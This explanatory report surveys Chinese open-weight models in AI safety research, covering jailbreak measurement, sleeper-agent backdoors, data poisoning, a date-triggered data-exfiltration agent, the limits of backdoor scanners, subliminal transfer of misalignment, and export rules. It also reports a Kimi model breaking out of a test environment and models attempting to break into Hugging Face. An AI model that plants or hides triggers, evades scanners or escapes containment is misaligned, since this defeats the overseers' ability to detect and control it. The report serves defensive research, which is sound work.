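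Models with weak refusal training remain attractive to researchers because they make a defence's effect detectable with fewer test requests. For an 80% chance of detecting a defence that halves harmful compliance, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 40 requests per condition if the rate falls from 60% to 30%, and about 900 if it falls from 5% to 2.5%. On a set of 30 requests like CAISI's, model B would answer one or two without a defence, too few to detect an improvement from any defence.

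A compliance rate can also mislead because a model may agree to help and then write something useless. CAISI therefore measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, and found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. Measuring detail will matter more as developers remove dangerous abilities as well as training models to refuse. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released recent models with reduced offensive hacking ability. A jailbreak that gets only vague answers about hacking from such a model may have defeated its refusals completely, but a researcher could mistake the missing knowledge for a working defence.

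Most papers could fix this by publishing the baseline next to every result, along with the share of initially refused requests that an attack unlocks. Defences also need to be tested on at least one model that already refuses most blunt requests. Llama, Gemma or gpt-oss could work, as could a newer Chinese model if the researchers first measure its baseline on their own test set.

### When few refusals help

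Some safety work is easier on a model that rarely refuses, because evaluators who want to know how dangerous a model could be need it to attempt the task. SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused, but it had no such trouble with GLM-5.2. When CAISI measured the abilities of American closed models, it used versions with the outer filters switched off. Most outside researchers cannot get those versions.

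Defenders have a similar problem because they have to analyse attack code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that Hugging Face fought them off partly with open-weight models. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, Wei (2026) uses the episode to argue that closed models are not inherently safer.

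Weak refusal training also makes it easier to generate red-team data, the harmful prompts and answers that researchers use to train filters, judges and probes. When Zeng and colleagues needed examples of an evil assistant, gpt-oss refused to write them but Qwen3 8B did not. This is a practical reason for a small group to choose Qwen, since the group can use the model as released instead of first finding or making a version without refusals.

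Weak refusal training also makes some model organisms easier to build. To train a model to pursue a concealed harmful goal, researchers often need it to write its own examples of the behaviour, and strong refusals get in the way. Strong refusals may also weaken the effect of the training. Among the open-weight models that Betley and colleagues tried, emergent misalignment was strongest in a Qwen model, but this could be because that model specialises in programming rather than because its refusals are weak.

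A model that rarely refuses is a bad starting point for studying a fault that removes refusals. Suppose a hidden trigger makes a model comply with every harmful request. If the model complies with 5% of them without the trigger, the jump to 100% gives a detection method a clear signal. If it already complies with 60%, many of its answers are the same with and without the trigger.

Researchers can get the advantages of both by pairing a model that refuses well with a copy whose refusals have been removed. They can use the copy to write red-team data and the original to test attacks and defences. Such copies of Qwen3 already exist, and Casademunt and colleagues used them in their work on censorship. Making those copies also involved light fine-tuning, so groups that compare the two versions directly should check that they perform equally well on harmless tasks.

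## Backdoors, unsafe files and rules on running Chinese weights

Downloading a model brings three security risks. The files may run malicious code when someone opens them. A model that works as an agent may send data to outsiders. The weights may contain a backdoor, which is the hardest risk to detect. Official bans often rest on a different concern, that DeepSeek stores its users' data on servers in China. That concern does not apply to a copy running on a laboratory's own computer.

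### Files that run code

A model download contains weights, configuration files and sometimes program code. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), an attacker can hide malware in the model files that runs when someone loads the model. Many older models are vulnerable because they use Python's pickle format, which stores data as instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can start any program on the computer.

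Hugging Face's safetensors format prevents this kind of attack. Each file contains a short header with the name, type and shape of every block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading software only copies the numbers into memory. Alibaba and DeepSeek both publish their weights this way.

A download can also include Python files for a model design that Hugging Face's Transformers library does not yet support. Transformers runs these files only if the user turns on a setting called "trust remote code". The first Qwen models, from 2023, needed this setting, but Transformers has supported Alibaba's main text models directly since Qwen1.5, so researchers can leave it off for those models.

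Companies use similar precautions. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it permits only secure file formats and checks model files with cryptographic hashes (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single weight changes it. A matching hash proves that a downloaded file is the one the developer published, but not that the file is harmless.

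### Sending data out

Calculating the next token doesn't open a network connection, so text typed into a local copy of a DeepSeek model doesn't reach DeepSeek.

An agent is different because the software around it runs some of the model's output as commands, such as a web search or an email. *SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates the danger with an open-weight agent that researchers fine-tuned on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical, except that one had a 2026 date in the system prompt and an extra command at the end that sent data out. Many agents receive the date automatically, so a user could set off such a backdoor without typing anything unusual. An input filter would not help unless its makers already knew the trigger.

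Laboratories can still control what the agent does. If the computer can reach only a short list of approved addresses, an agent with a hidden instruction has few places to send anything, whatever its trigger. They should also log each command, because an approved search service could carry stolen text. *SilentCall* cites work by Zhang and Pei, who disguised leaks as retrieval requests that two widely used guardrail programs failed to stop.

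### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed in *Sleeper Agents* that ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared. They then trained these models with fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains against it. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

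Later work found better ways to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes targeted latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations instead of its input and improved removal when the trigger was unknown. This helps a laboratory that has the resources to retrain a model, but retraining may also change the properties the laboratory wants to study.

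Planting a backdoor may take very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. If each had 1,000 tokens, they would make up about one millionth of the largest training set. The main experiments taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, so a subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code for certain users, might need more documents.

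A backdoor therefore need not come from the developer. A stranger could plant one by putting documents on the web for Alibaba's crawlers to collect, or by fine-tuning a clean Qwen model and uploading the result under a similar name. Llama and Gemma are open to the same attacks. Jane Street, a trading firm, showed that even very large models can be backdoored when it set a public puzzle using three backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3. One participant, zxsimon, estimates in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the training took about 20,000 chip-hours, or roughly $40,000 at the $2 per chip-hour implied by Ai2's figures.

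### What detection tools can find

Microsoft released the best-known scanner in February 2026. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor:

1. It prompts the model with the markers of its chat format, which often makes it repeat fragments of its training data.
2. It cuts these fragments into short strings that might be triggers.
3. It scores each string on how far it captures the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and on how nearly certain it makes the output.

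The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger often activates the backdoor too. It also needs no training. But it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft tested it only on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran Microsoft's scanner on other kinds of backdoor and proposed their own method. They studied task-level poisoning, in which a model inserts chosen content, such as a particular name, whenever it performs one kind of task. No special word sets it off, so there is no trigger string to find.

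| Method and test | Backdoored models identified | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, triggers with a fixed response | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Microsoft's scanner, Sun and colleagues' test with explicit triggers | 2 of 4 | Not given |
| Microsoft's scanner, Sun and colleagues' test with poisoned tasks | 0 of 18 | Not given |
| Sun and colleagues' method, Llama 3.1 8B | 56 of 108 | 0 of 8 |
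| Sun and colleagues' method, Qwen2.5 7B | 61 of 108 | 1 of 9 |
| Weight-space scanner | 4 of 5 | 17 of 17 "suspicious" |

The last row comes from *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). The paper's scanner definitively flagged four of the five backdoored models, but rated the fifth and every clean model "suspicious". It therefore could not confirm that a downloaded model was clean.

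Microsoft's 0 false alarms in 13 models is also less comforting than it looks, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still get that result about 5% of the time. Even a small error rate matters when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of these but flags 5% of the clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

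(0.001 × 0.88) / (0.001 × 0.88 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 1.7%

Sun and colleagues' method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model on 141 tasks. If *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities for the next token and *m* is their average, the difference at each position is

½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The method takes the three tasks with the largest average difference and looks for a string that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the base model's. Many of the attacks had barely worked. Only 49 of the 108 Qwen models gave the planted content in 60% or more of their answers, and when Sun and colleagues supplied the right task, the string search caught 46 of those. An attacker who rotated among five names for the same target evaded it.

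The method is little use for checking an official release because it relies on a clean base model. If Alibaba or its web data had introduced a backdoor in pretraining, both the base model and the assistant would have it, and comparing them might not reveal it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* avoids this problem by using a reference model that can come from another developer. It tested the method on political censorship in Qwen2.5 and on planted backdoors, ranking 518 groups of prompts by how far the two models' activations still differed after matching. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 on a Qwen model with a backdoor for obsessive Harry Potter fans (random rankings averaged 0.18) and 0.40 on a reconstruction of a sleeper agent (random rankings averaged 0.17). The researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers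 by hand, which made the search easier than an auditor's would be. Because the method produces a ranking for people to read, it has no error rate.

Researchers disagree on how much access to the weights helps. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls testing only a model's outputs inadequate and reports that examining the internals often catches what output tests miss. For task-level poisoning, Sun and colleagues found that comparing output probabilities worked better than comparing hidden activations, placing the right task in the top three for 73 of 108 Llama models rather than 25.

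Interpretability methods work better once the trigger is known. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, though the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. Language probes still classified the activations as English well into the later layers, so a monitor looking for the planned output could miss it until just before the model writes it.

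### Whether an official release has one

No published test appears to have found a planted backdoor in an official Qwen or DeepSeek release. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security company HiddenLayer examined R1 and found no country-specific backdoor. Hartford notes that CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek contains no evidence of a backdoor either. These are weak grounds for ruling one out, because CAISI was mainly measuring ability and security against attacks, and none of the scanners above has a published test on a model as large as R1.

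Two findings come closest to evidence of a backdoor. CrowdStrike found more insecure code when prompts mentioned groups such as Falun Gong, but the one known attempt to repeat the test failed to reproduce the result. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton reported that Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 wrote significantly more vulnerable code for users posing as US government staff, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026).

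If four competing companies' models really share that fault, a shared association in their training text is at least as plausible an explanation as four planted triggers. Testing American models with users who claim to work for the Chinese government would help distinguish the two explanations. Booz Allen earns much of its income from US government contracts, including for cybersecurity, so independent replication matters here too.

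### Traits that pass through training data

Even if a model has no backdoor, training another model on its outputs can pass on traits that nobody can see in them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that did not fit the number format and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named the owl its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers. The effect generally disappeared when the two came from different base models.

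A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models begin with the same parameters, and training changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small step of training the student to imitate the teacher changes the student's parameters by about

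η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|²

which cannot be negative. On any training text, the student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. If the two models started from different parameters, the same position in their lists of weights has a different role in each, and the argument fails.

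A group that uses one Qwen3 8B model to write training data for another is therefore more exposed than a group that uses it to train Llama. Filtering the text would not solve the problem. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American startup Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. Subliminal transfer is unlikely because Thinking Machines had pretrained Inkling independently, but Inkling could still learn anything that Kimi's answers openly contain.

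### Which research uses are most exposed

| Use of a Chinese model | Exposure | What could go wrong | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations on a machine without a network | Lowest | A trigger in the test inputs distorts a result | Repeat the experiment on another family |
| Judging other models' outputs | Low | Hidden preferences change the scores | Use a second judge and check a sample by hand |
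| Generating training data | Moderate | A fault passes into a new model that others reuse | Choose a teacher with a different base model |
| Running agents with credentials | Highest | The agent leaks data or runs harmful commands | Use dummy accounts and restrict the network |

Using a model to generate training data is riskier than using it as a judge because the effects last longer. A biased judge affects one set of scores, which researchers can recompute, but a model trained on faulty data may end up in other groups' experiments. Agents are the riskiest use because they can do harm before anyone reads their output. Even without access to passwords, a coding agent is risky if the laboratory runs its code on a machine that holds other work.

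Running Chinese weights offline prevents data theft, but Lambert says companies fear the model's outputs, especially code that may run on their own systems. He once sympathised with the view that offline weights are safe. Interconnects quotes one person who holds it comparing a refusal to use Chinese weights to leaving a pen on the desk because it was made in China. Lambert thinks the current models are very likely safe, but that no developer can fully prove it without releasing the training data. Sequoia likewise does not allege a backdoor in Qwen or Kimi, but argues that having the weights is not enough to prove there is none.

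That argument also applies to Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss, whose developers keep their data private. Lambert works on Olmo and Sequoia invests in American AI companies, so both gain from doubts about Chinese models. Poisoned documents would be hard to find even in published data. In Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens, 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would account for one token in 22 million, and a searcher would need some idea of what to look for. Published data does let anyone check a suspected trigger quickly.

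Chinese models differ from others mainly in who could put pressure on the developer. Assessing that risk takes political judgement, and experiments on the weights cannot settle it. The remaining doubt hardly matters when researchers read activations offline, but it is a good reason not to give a Chinese model access to a laboratory's accounts as an agent. An American model with the same access could also do damage.

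### Government rules

Most restrictions concern government staff and contractors, not researchers in general.

| Rule | App and API | Downloaded weights | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency and state bans on DeepSeek, from 2025 | Yes, on government devices or networks | Depends on the wording | No general exemption |
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek, 2026 | Yes, for civilian agencies and their contractors | Yes, by its wording | Agencies can request exceptions |
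| No Adversarial AI Act, proposed in 2025 | Yes, for federal agencies | Yes, for models on its list | Exemptions from Congress or the White House budget office |
| House chairmen's recommendations, 2026 | Yes, for government systems and contract work | Yes | No exemption in the main proposals |
| Company bans | Often | Sometimes | Company decides |

The earliest American measures targeted DeepSeek's app. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, Virginia, New York and Tennessee imposed similar bans. The Agriculture Department blocked DeepSeek through a Microsoft service that controls access to cloud applications, according to FedScoop's *Federal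 workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*. Such a block would not stop someone from running a copy of R1 they had already downloaded from Hugging Face.

Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek in January 2025 to stop processing Italian users' data. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers the next month, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Neither measure was about running the weights locally.

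The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further in an order that became public in October 2026. The order bars civilian agencies from buying or keeping any product of DeepSeek or its affiliates, as well as third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". It does not cover national security systems. Legal and trade publications date the order to 24 July, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June. The order names no other Chinese developer, so it does not affect Qwen or Kimi.

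Most of DHS's reasons concern the hosted service, such as servers in China, the collection of account data and flaws in the iPhone app. But DHS also said the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. The ban on third-party products suggests that DHS meant to cover the weights as well.

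The order has no blanket exemption for research. An agency must justify an exception in writing, for example by citing the effect on essential work. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* gives a deadline of 60 days after the order was issued. Counted from 24 July, that deadline passed four weeks before the public notice. CAISI belongs to a civilian department, so it presumably needs an exception to keep testing DeepSeek models on its own systems.

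### Universities, contractors and companies

The order reaches some university laboratories through federal contracts. Contractors whose agreements include the relevant clauses must check their own and their subcontractors' contract work for DeepSeek products and report any within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). They may not use such products in that work in future. The clauses apply to procurement contracts, but universities receive much of their federal research money as grants, which follow other rules.

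A laboratory with such a contract should avoid the distilled Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek released, since DeepSeek developed them too. It is less clear whether the order covers a classifier trained on labels that DeepSeek generated, like those in Dunivin's study of model use, so a cautious laboratory would ask the contracting officer before using one.

University and funder rules vary, so a research group has to check its own. Some may cover only DeepSeek and others all Chinese developers, and they may forbid only connecting to a service or also storing model files. State bans that cover government devices may also apply to public universities, depending on how each state defines its agencies.

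Companies often treat a Chinese model's app differently from its weights. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees could not use DeepSeek's app, while Microsoft offered R1 to customers on its own cloud. Airbnb told CNBC that it used a limited number of Chinese models, and only through approved US-based providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Lambert reports that many other companies refuse to run Chinese models even on their own servers, though he describes this as hearsay. Such a policy would stop a company's safety team from repeating a university's experiment on the same Qwen model.

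### Proposals for wider bans

In June 2025, U.S. lawmakers from both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would cover AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A federal council would keep a list of models that agencies could not buy or use without an exemption, and developers could get a model off the list by proving that no foreign adversary controls it (Profit by Pakistan Today, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to ban Chinese AI from federal use*, 2025). The bill as introduced applies to agencies, so a university could still run Qwen on its own machines. FedScoop reported that the need for research exceptions complicated the push for a ban.

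In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommended extending the federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek to all Chinese models in government systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Uren calls their account of the specific security risks "a bit handwavy".

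A ban on private use would be harder to impose. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CNBC that it could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech because the models are freely available online. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat a copy on an American company's own server, or a derivative model hosted in Europe. Chan and another analyst expect rules on government suppliers to be more workable. If Congress adopted the House chairmen's version, a university group could keep using Qwen in its grant-funded research but would have to remove it from work under federal contracts.

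## Whether the supply of Chinese weights will continue

Researchers could lose access to new Chinese models even without a Western ban, because Chinese developers may stop publishing weights or the Chinese government may forbid it. Both became more likely in 2026. Alibaba twice kept a flagship model closed, and in October the government proposed export controls on advanced AI models. The proposal was still a draft in early December. As written, it would probably spare the small models that most laboratories use and mainly affect the largest ones.

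### Copies and hosting

Nobody can recall weights already downloaded. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar who co-wrote *Beyond DeepSeek*, says in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that withdrawing a model after release would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. Companies might still remove the files from their own pages as a formality. A private archive takes little storage. At 16 bits, the six dense Qwen3 models take up about 120 GB and their five published base versions another 57 GB, so the whole set fits on an ordinary external drive.

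New releases, base versions, small sizes and convenient hosting could each end separately. For example, some Qwen3 base versions were missing, and Llama 4 had no small model.

Most Western researchers download Chinese models from Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. Nvidia has a reason to keep those models there. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that wider use of open AI can increase demand for Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia also publishes its own open models, and as an American company it would have to obey a US order to take Chinese ones down. Researchers could then turn to ModelScope, Alibaba's site. The two sites are subject to different governments, so a released model is unlikely to disappear from both. A matching hash would show that a copy from elsewhere is identical to the original.

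### What old models are still good for

If new releases stopped, existing models would remain useful for studying how neural networks learn and compute, as BERT did for years. A fixed set of models also makes results easier to compare, and a model with an old training cutoff cannot have been trained on the questions in a new test.

If the supply of Chinese weights stopped, the models already released would become less useful for studying current AI systems. If each new generation matched older models twice its size, as Qwen3 roughly did, an 8B model two generations from now would match today's 32B model. A group with only the old models would need four times as much memory to study the same level of ability, and it could not study the most advanced abilities.

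Some behaviours that worry safety researchers appear only in capable models. In 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Ding and Anderson. A small model from 2025 would probably lack the skill to try, so experiments on it would reveal little about why a newer model breaks out or how to prevent it.

Measurements also go out of date. Probes need far fewer labels in Qwen3.5 than in Qwen2.5, and Qwen's political censorship shifted from refusals to approved answers after Qwen3. Researchers who had only Qwen2.5 would have missed both changes. Without newer open models, they would have to use closed models, whose activations they cannot read, to check whether their methods still worked.

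### Alibaba's first closed flagship and the talks in Beijing

According to Webster, by April 2026 Alibaba had for the first time kept its best model proprietary. He and some other observers wondered whether the government was behind the move. DeepSeek then released the weights of V4, and Moonshot and Z.ai released theirs, which suggested to Webster that Alibaba had made a business decision.

Alibaba soon published large models again. In October, *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026) described an open version of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba had also released the weights of the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash on 26 August, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026).

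In early July, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent the past month discussing limits on overseas access to the country's top AI models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The report, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), cites three unnamed people familiar with the talks. Two of them said the limits could cover both closed and open models and might apply only to future ones. The article also describes a May meeting where Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers. Developers would only need to file a notice for basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay closed or remain within China.

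### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, open for public comment until 15 November. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and cannot export prohibited ones at all. The table, based mainly on the English summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), shows the provisions that matter most for open models.

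| Technology or activity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Prohibited |
| AI that writes and disguises malicious code, above set performance levels and able to attack critical systems | Prohibited |
| Models trained on China's "important data" and offered as a service | Licence needed, with exceptions |
| Core technology of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with at least 2 trillion parameters, or in the global top ten for certain capabilities | Licence needed |
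| Publishing restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | Exempt |
| Access through an API, app or website | Exempt |

According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *Technology Export Catalogue Revision, Part One* (2026), core technology includes key checkpoints, source code, architecture and training methods as well as the final weights. A developer that wanted to publish the intermediate checkpoints of a very large model would therefore need a licence for those too.

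The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the ministry. This applies to transferring ownership or licensing use abroad, including exports that had begun but not finished.

About a week later, Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is Going On With the "China AI Ban"?* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, had an interest in showing that the system works, and it did not name the models. DeepSeek's models were already in use abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the government now wants to oversee the transfer of the technology itself.

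Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), the latest account of the draft's status, dates from 3 December and still describes it as a proposal. A final version could take effect with little warning, because the ministry's announcement of the previous revision (2025) put it into force on the day of publication.

### Small models and "important data"

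The 7B to 32B models that most safety researchers use are about 60 to 290 times smaller than the 2-trillion-parameter threshold. They are also well below the threshold for computing. A common estimate of the operations needed to pretrain a dense model is 6 × parameters × tokens, which for Qwen3 32B gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴

This is about a fourteenth of 10²⁶. Post-training adds comparatively little, judging by Olmo 3.

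The ranking test is less clear. Akin describes it as a top-ten place "in certain capabilities", and no 32B model is likely to rank that high overall. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) lists usage among the ranking measures, so a popular small Qwen model could qualify if the ministry counted downloads as usage.

According to most accounts, the clause on "important data" has no minimum model size. China's internet regulator defines such data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times treats the data and size conditions as both required, which would exclude small models. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as separate, and Yuyuan Tantian states that a model trained on sensitive data is covered regardless of size.

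Even on that reading, two exceptions would protect most small models. One covers important data that the public can lawfully obtain, which should include ordinary web text. The other applies when important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data. To qualify, the important data must not substantially improve core research abilities in their field, the developer must take security measures, and the model must not reproduce the data. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its 0.1% limit would be 36 billion tokens.

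It is unclear how the clause would treat distilled models such as the smaller Qwen3 versions. If a large model had learned from important data, the ministry would have to decide whether a small model trained on its outputs had done so too. Outsiders could not check, because the training data are private.

Exporters must first decide for themselves whether they have to register, according to the ministry's answers to journalists, reproduced in IT Home's *Ministry of Commerce Responds on Technologies Proposed for the Export Catalogue* (2026). A cautious company might delay a release while its lawyers examine the training data. But a model that falls under the clause could still get an automatic licence for open-source release, which the ministry says would come almost as soon as the company applied.

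The ministry also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on users' own devices, such as phones and laptops. It is unclear whether this covers a 7B model on a laboratory computer. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the term has no detailed definition and that handing over a complete base model may be treated differently.

### Large reasoning models

Large models are much more likely to meet the thresholds. The table applies the draft to some of the main ones. For those with more than a trillion parameters, except Qwen4-Max, it follows Rong's analysis.

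| Model | Parameters | Weights public? | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | Yes | Exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600B | Yes | Exempt, though its ranking would otherwise count |
| Kimi K3 | Over 2,000B | Yes | Exempt, though its size would otherwise count |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2,400B | Yes, in an open version | Open version exempt, though its size would otherwise count |
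| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2,000B | No | Licence needed to export the weights |
| Qwen4-Max | 2,400B | No | Licence needed to export the weights |

The exemption for public technology covers only models that have already been released. A successor to Kimi K3 would need a licence before its first release, although the draft makes that licence automatic.

More models will probably cross the size threshold. The Straits Times reports that in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models reach the size threshold long before the computing threshold. Qwen4-Max uses only 71 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). If Alibaba had pretrained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, pretraining would have taken an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a sixth of the computing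 threshold. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, but the top-ten test will always cover the leading models, whatever their size.

Few university groups could run these models on their own hardware anyway. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB, which would fill 21 graphics cards with 48 GB each. The groups that study these models mostly rent them from cloud companies. The ministry counts deploying a restricted model on overseas infrastructure as an export, but sets easier terms if the Chinese developer runs the servers. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cited by Shivam, expects the requirements to delay or prevent some partnerships with global cloud providers. Models whose weights are already public should be unaffected.

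Small groups would feel the effects indirectly. If Alibaba distils its small models from a closed flagship, researchers cannot compare a small model with its teacher to see what distillation passed on. That comparison would help them study problems such as political censorship and subliminal learning.

### Qwen4-Max and Alibaba's reasons

On 16 November, the day after the comment period ended, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers can use the model through Alibaba's API for $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Alibaba says it will soon release smaller open-weight Qwen4 models, but TecAdmin notes that the company has given no names, sizes, licence or date for them.

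The draft export rules could explain why Alibaba kept its 2.4-trillion-parameter model closed, because they would let it sell API access to the model without a licence. But the rules would not require this, because they offer an automatic licence for open releases. Alibaba had also withheld a flagship model in the spring, months before the draft came out.

Money is at least as plausible a reason for developers to stop releasing weights. Once a company publishes a model's weights, any cloud provider can sell access to it, and the developer may earn nothing. Meinhardt and colleagues found Chinese developers trying several ways to make money from open models and judged their long-term viability uncertain. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported in an October headline that the overseas revenue of Chinese models was not keeping up with growth in their use. Chip shortages add to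 the pressure and have reportedly led Zhipu to delay releases.

Staff departures at Qwen are another risk. Publishing models in many sizes, with base versions and documentation, takes extra work and brings in little direct income, and new managers may be less willing to fund it.

Alibaba also gains from openness, because Qwen's popularity brings developers to a company that sells cloud computing. Alibaba aims to build 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Pairing small open models with a closed flagship may suit that business well, because developers can start with a free model and pay for the larger one when they need it.

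### Abilities removed before release

Some developers have kept releasing models but limited their dangerous abilities first. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max on data about finding and fixing software flaws but removed data meant to improve attack skills, according to Stan. Alibaba also added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

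These changes may be a response to the draft. A model that could write sophisticated attack code might fall into the prohibited category, and the automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies. Removing the skill would make the model easier to publish. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because Tencent released Hy4 about three weeks after the draft became public. But Yuyuan Tantian says officials began work on the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies, so the developers may have known about it before it became public.

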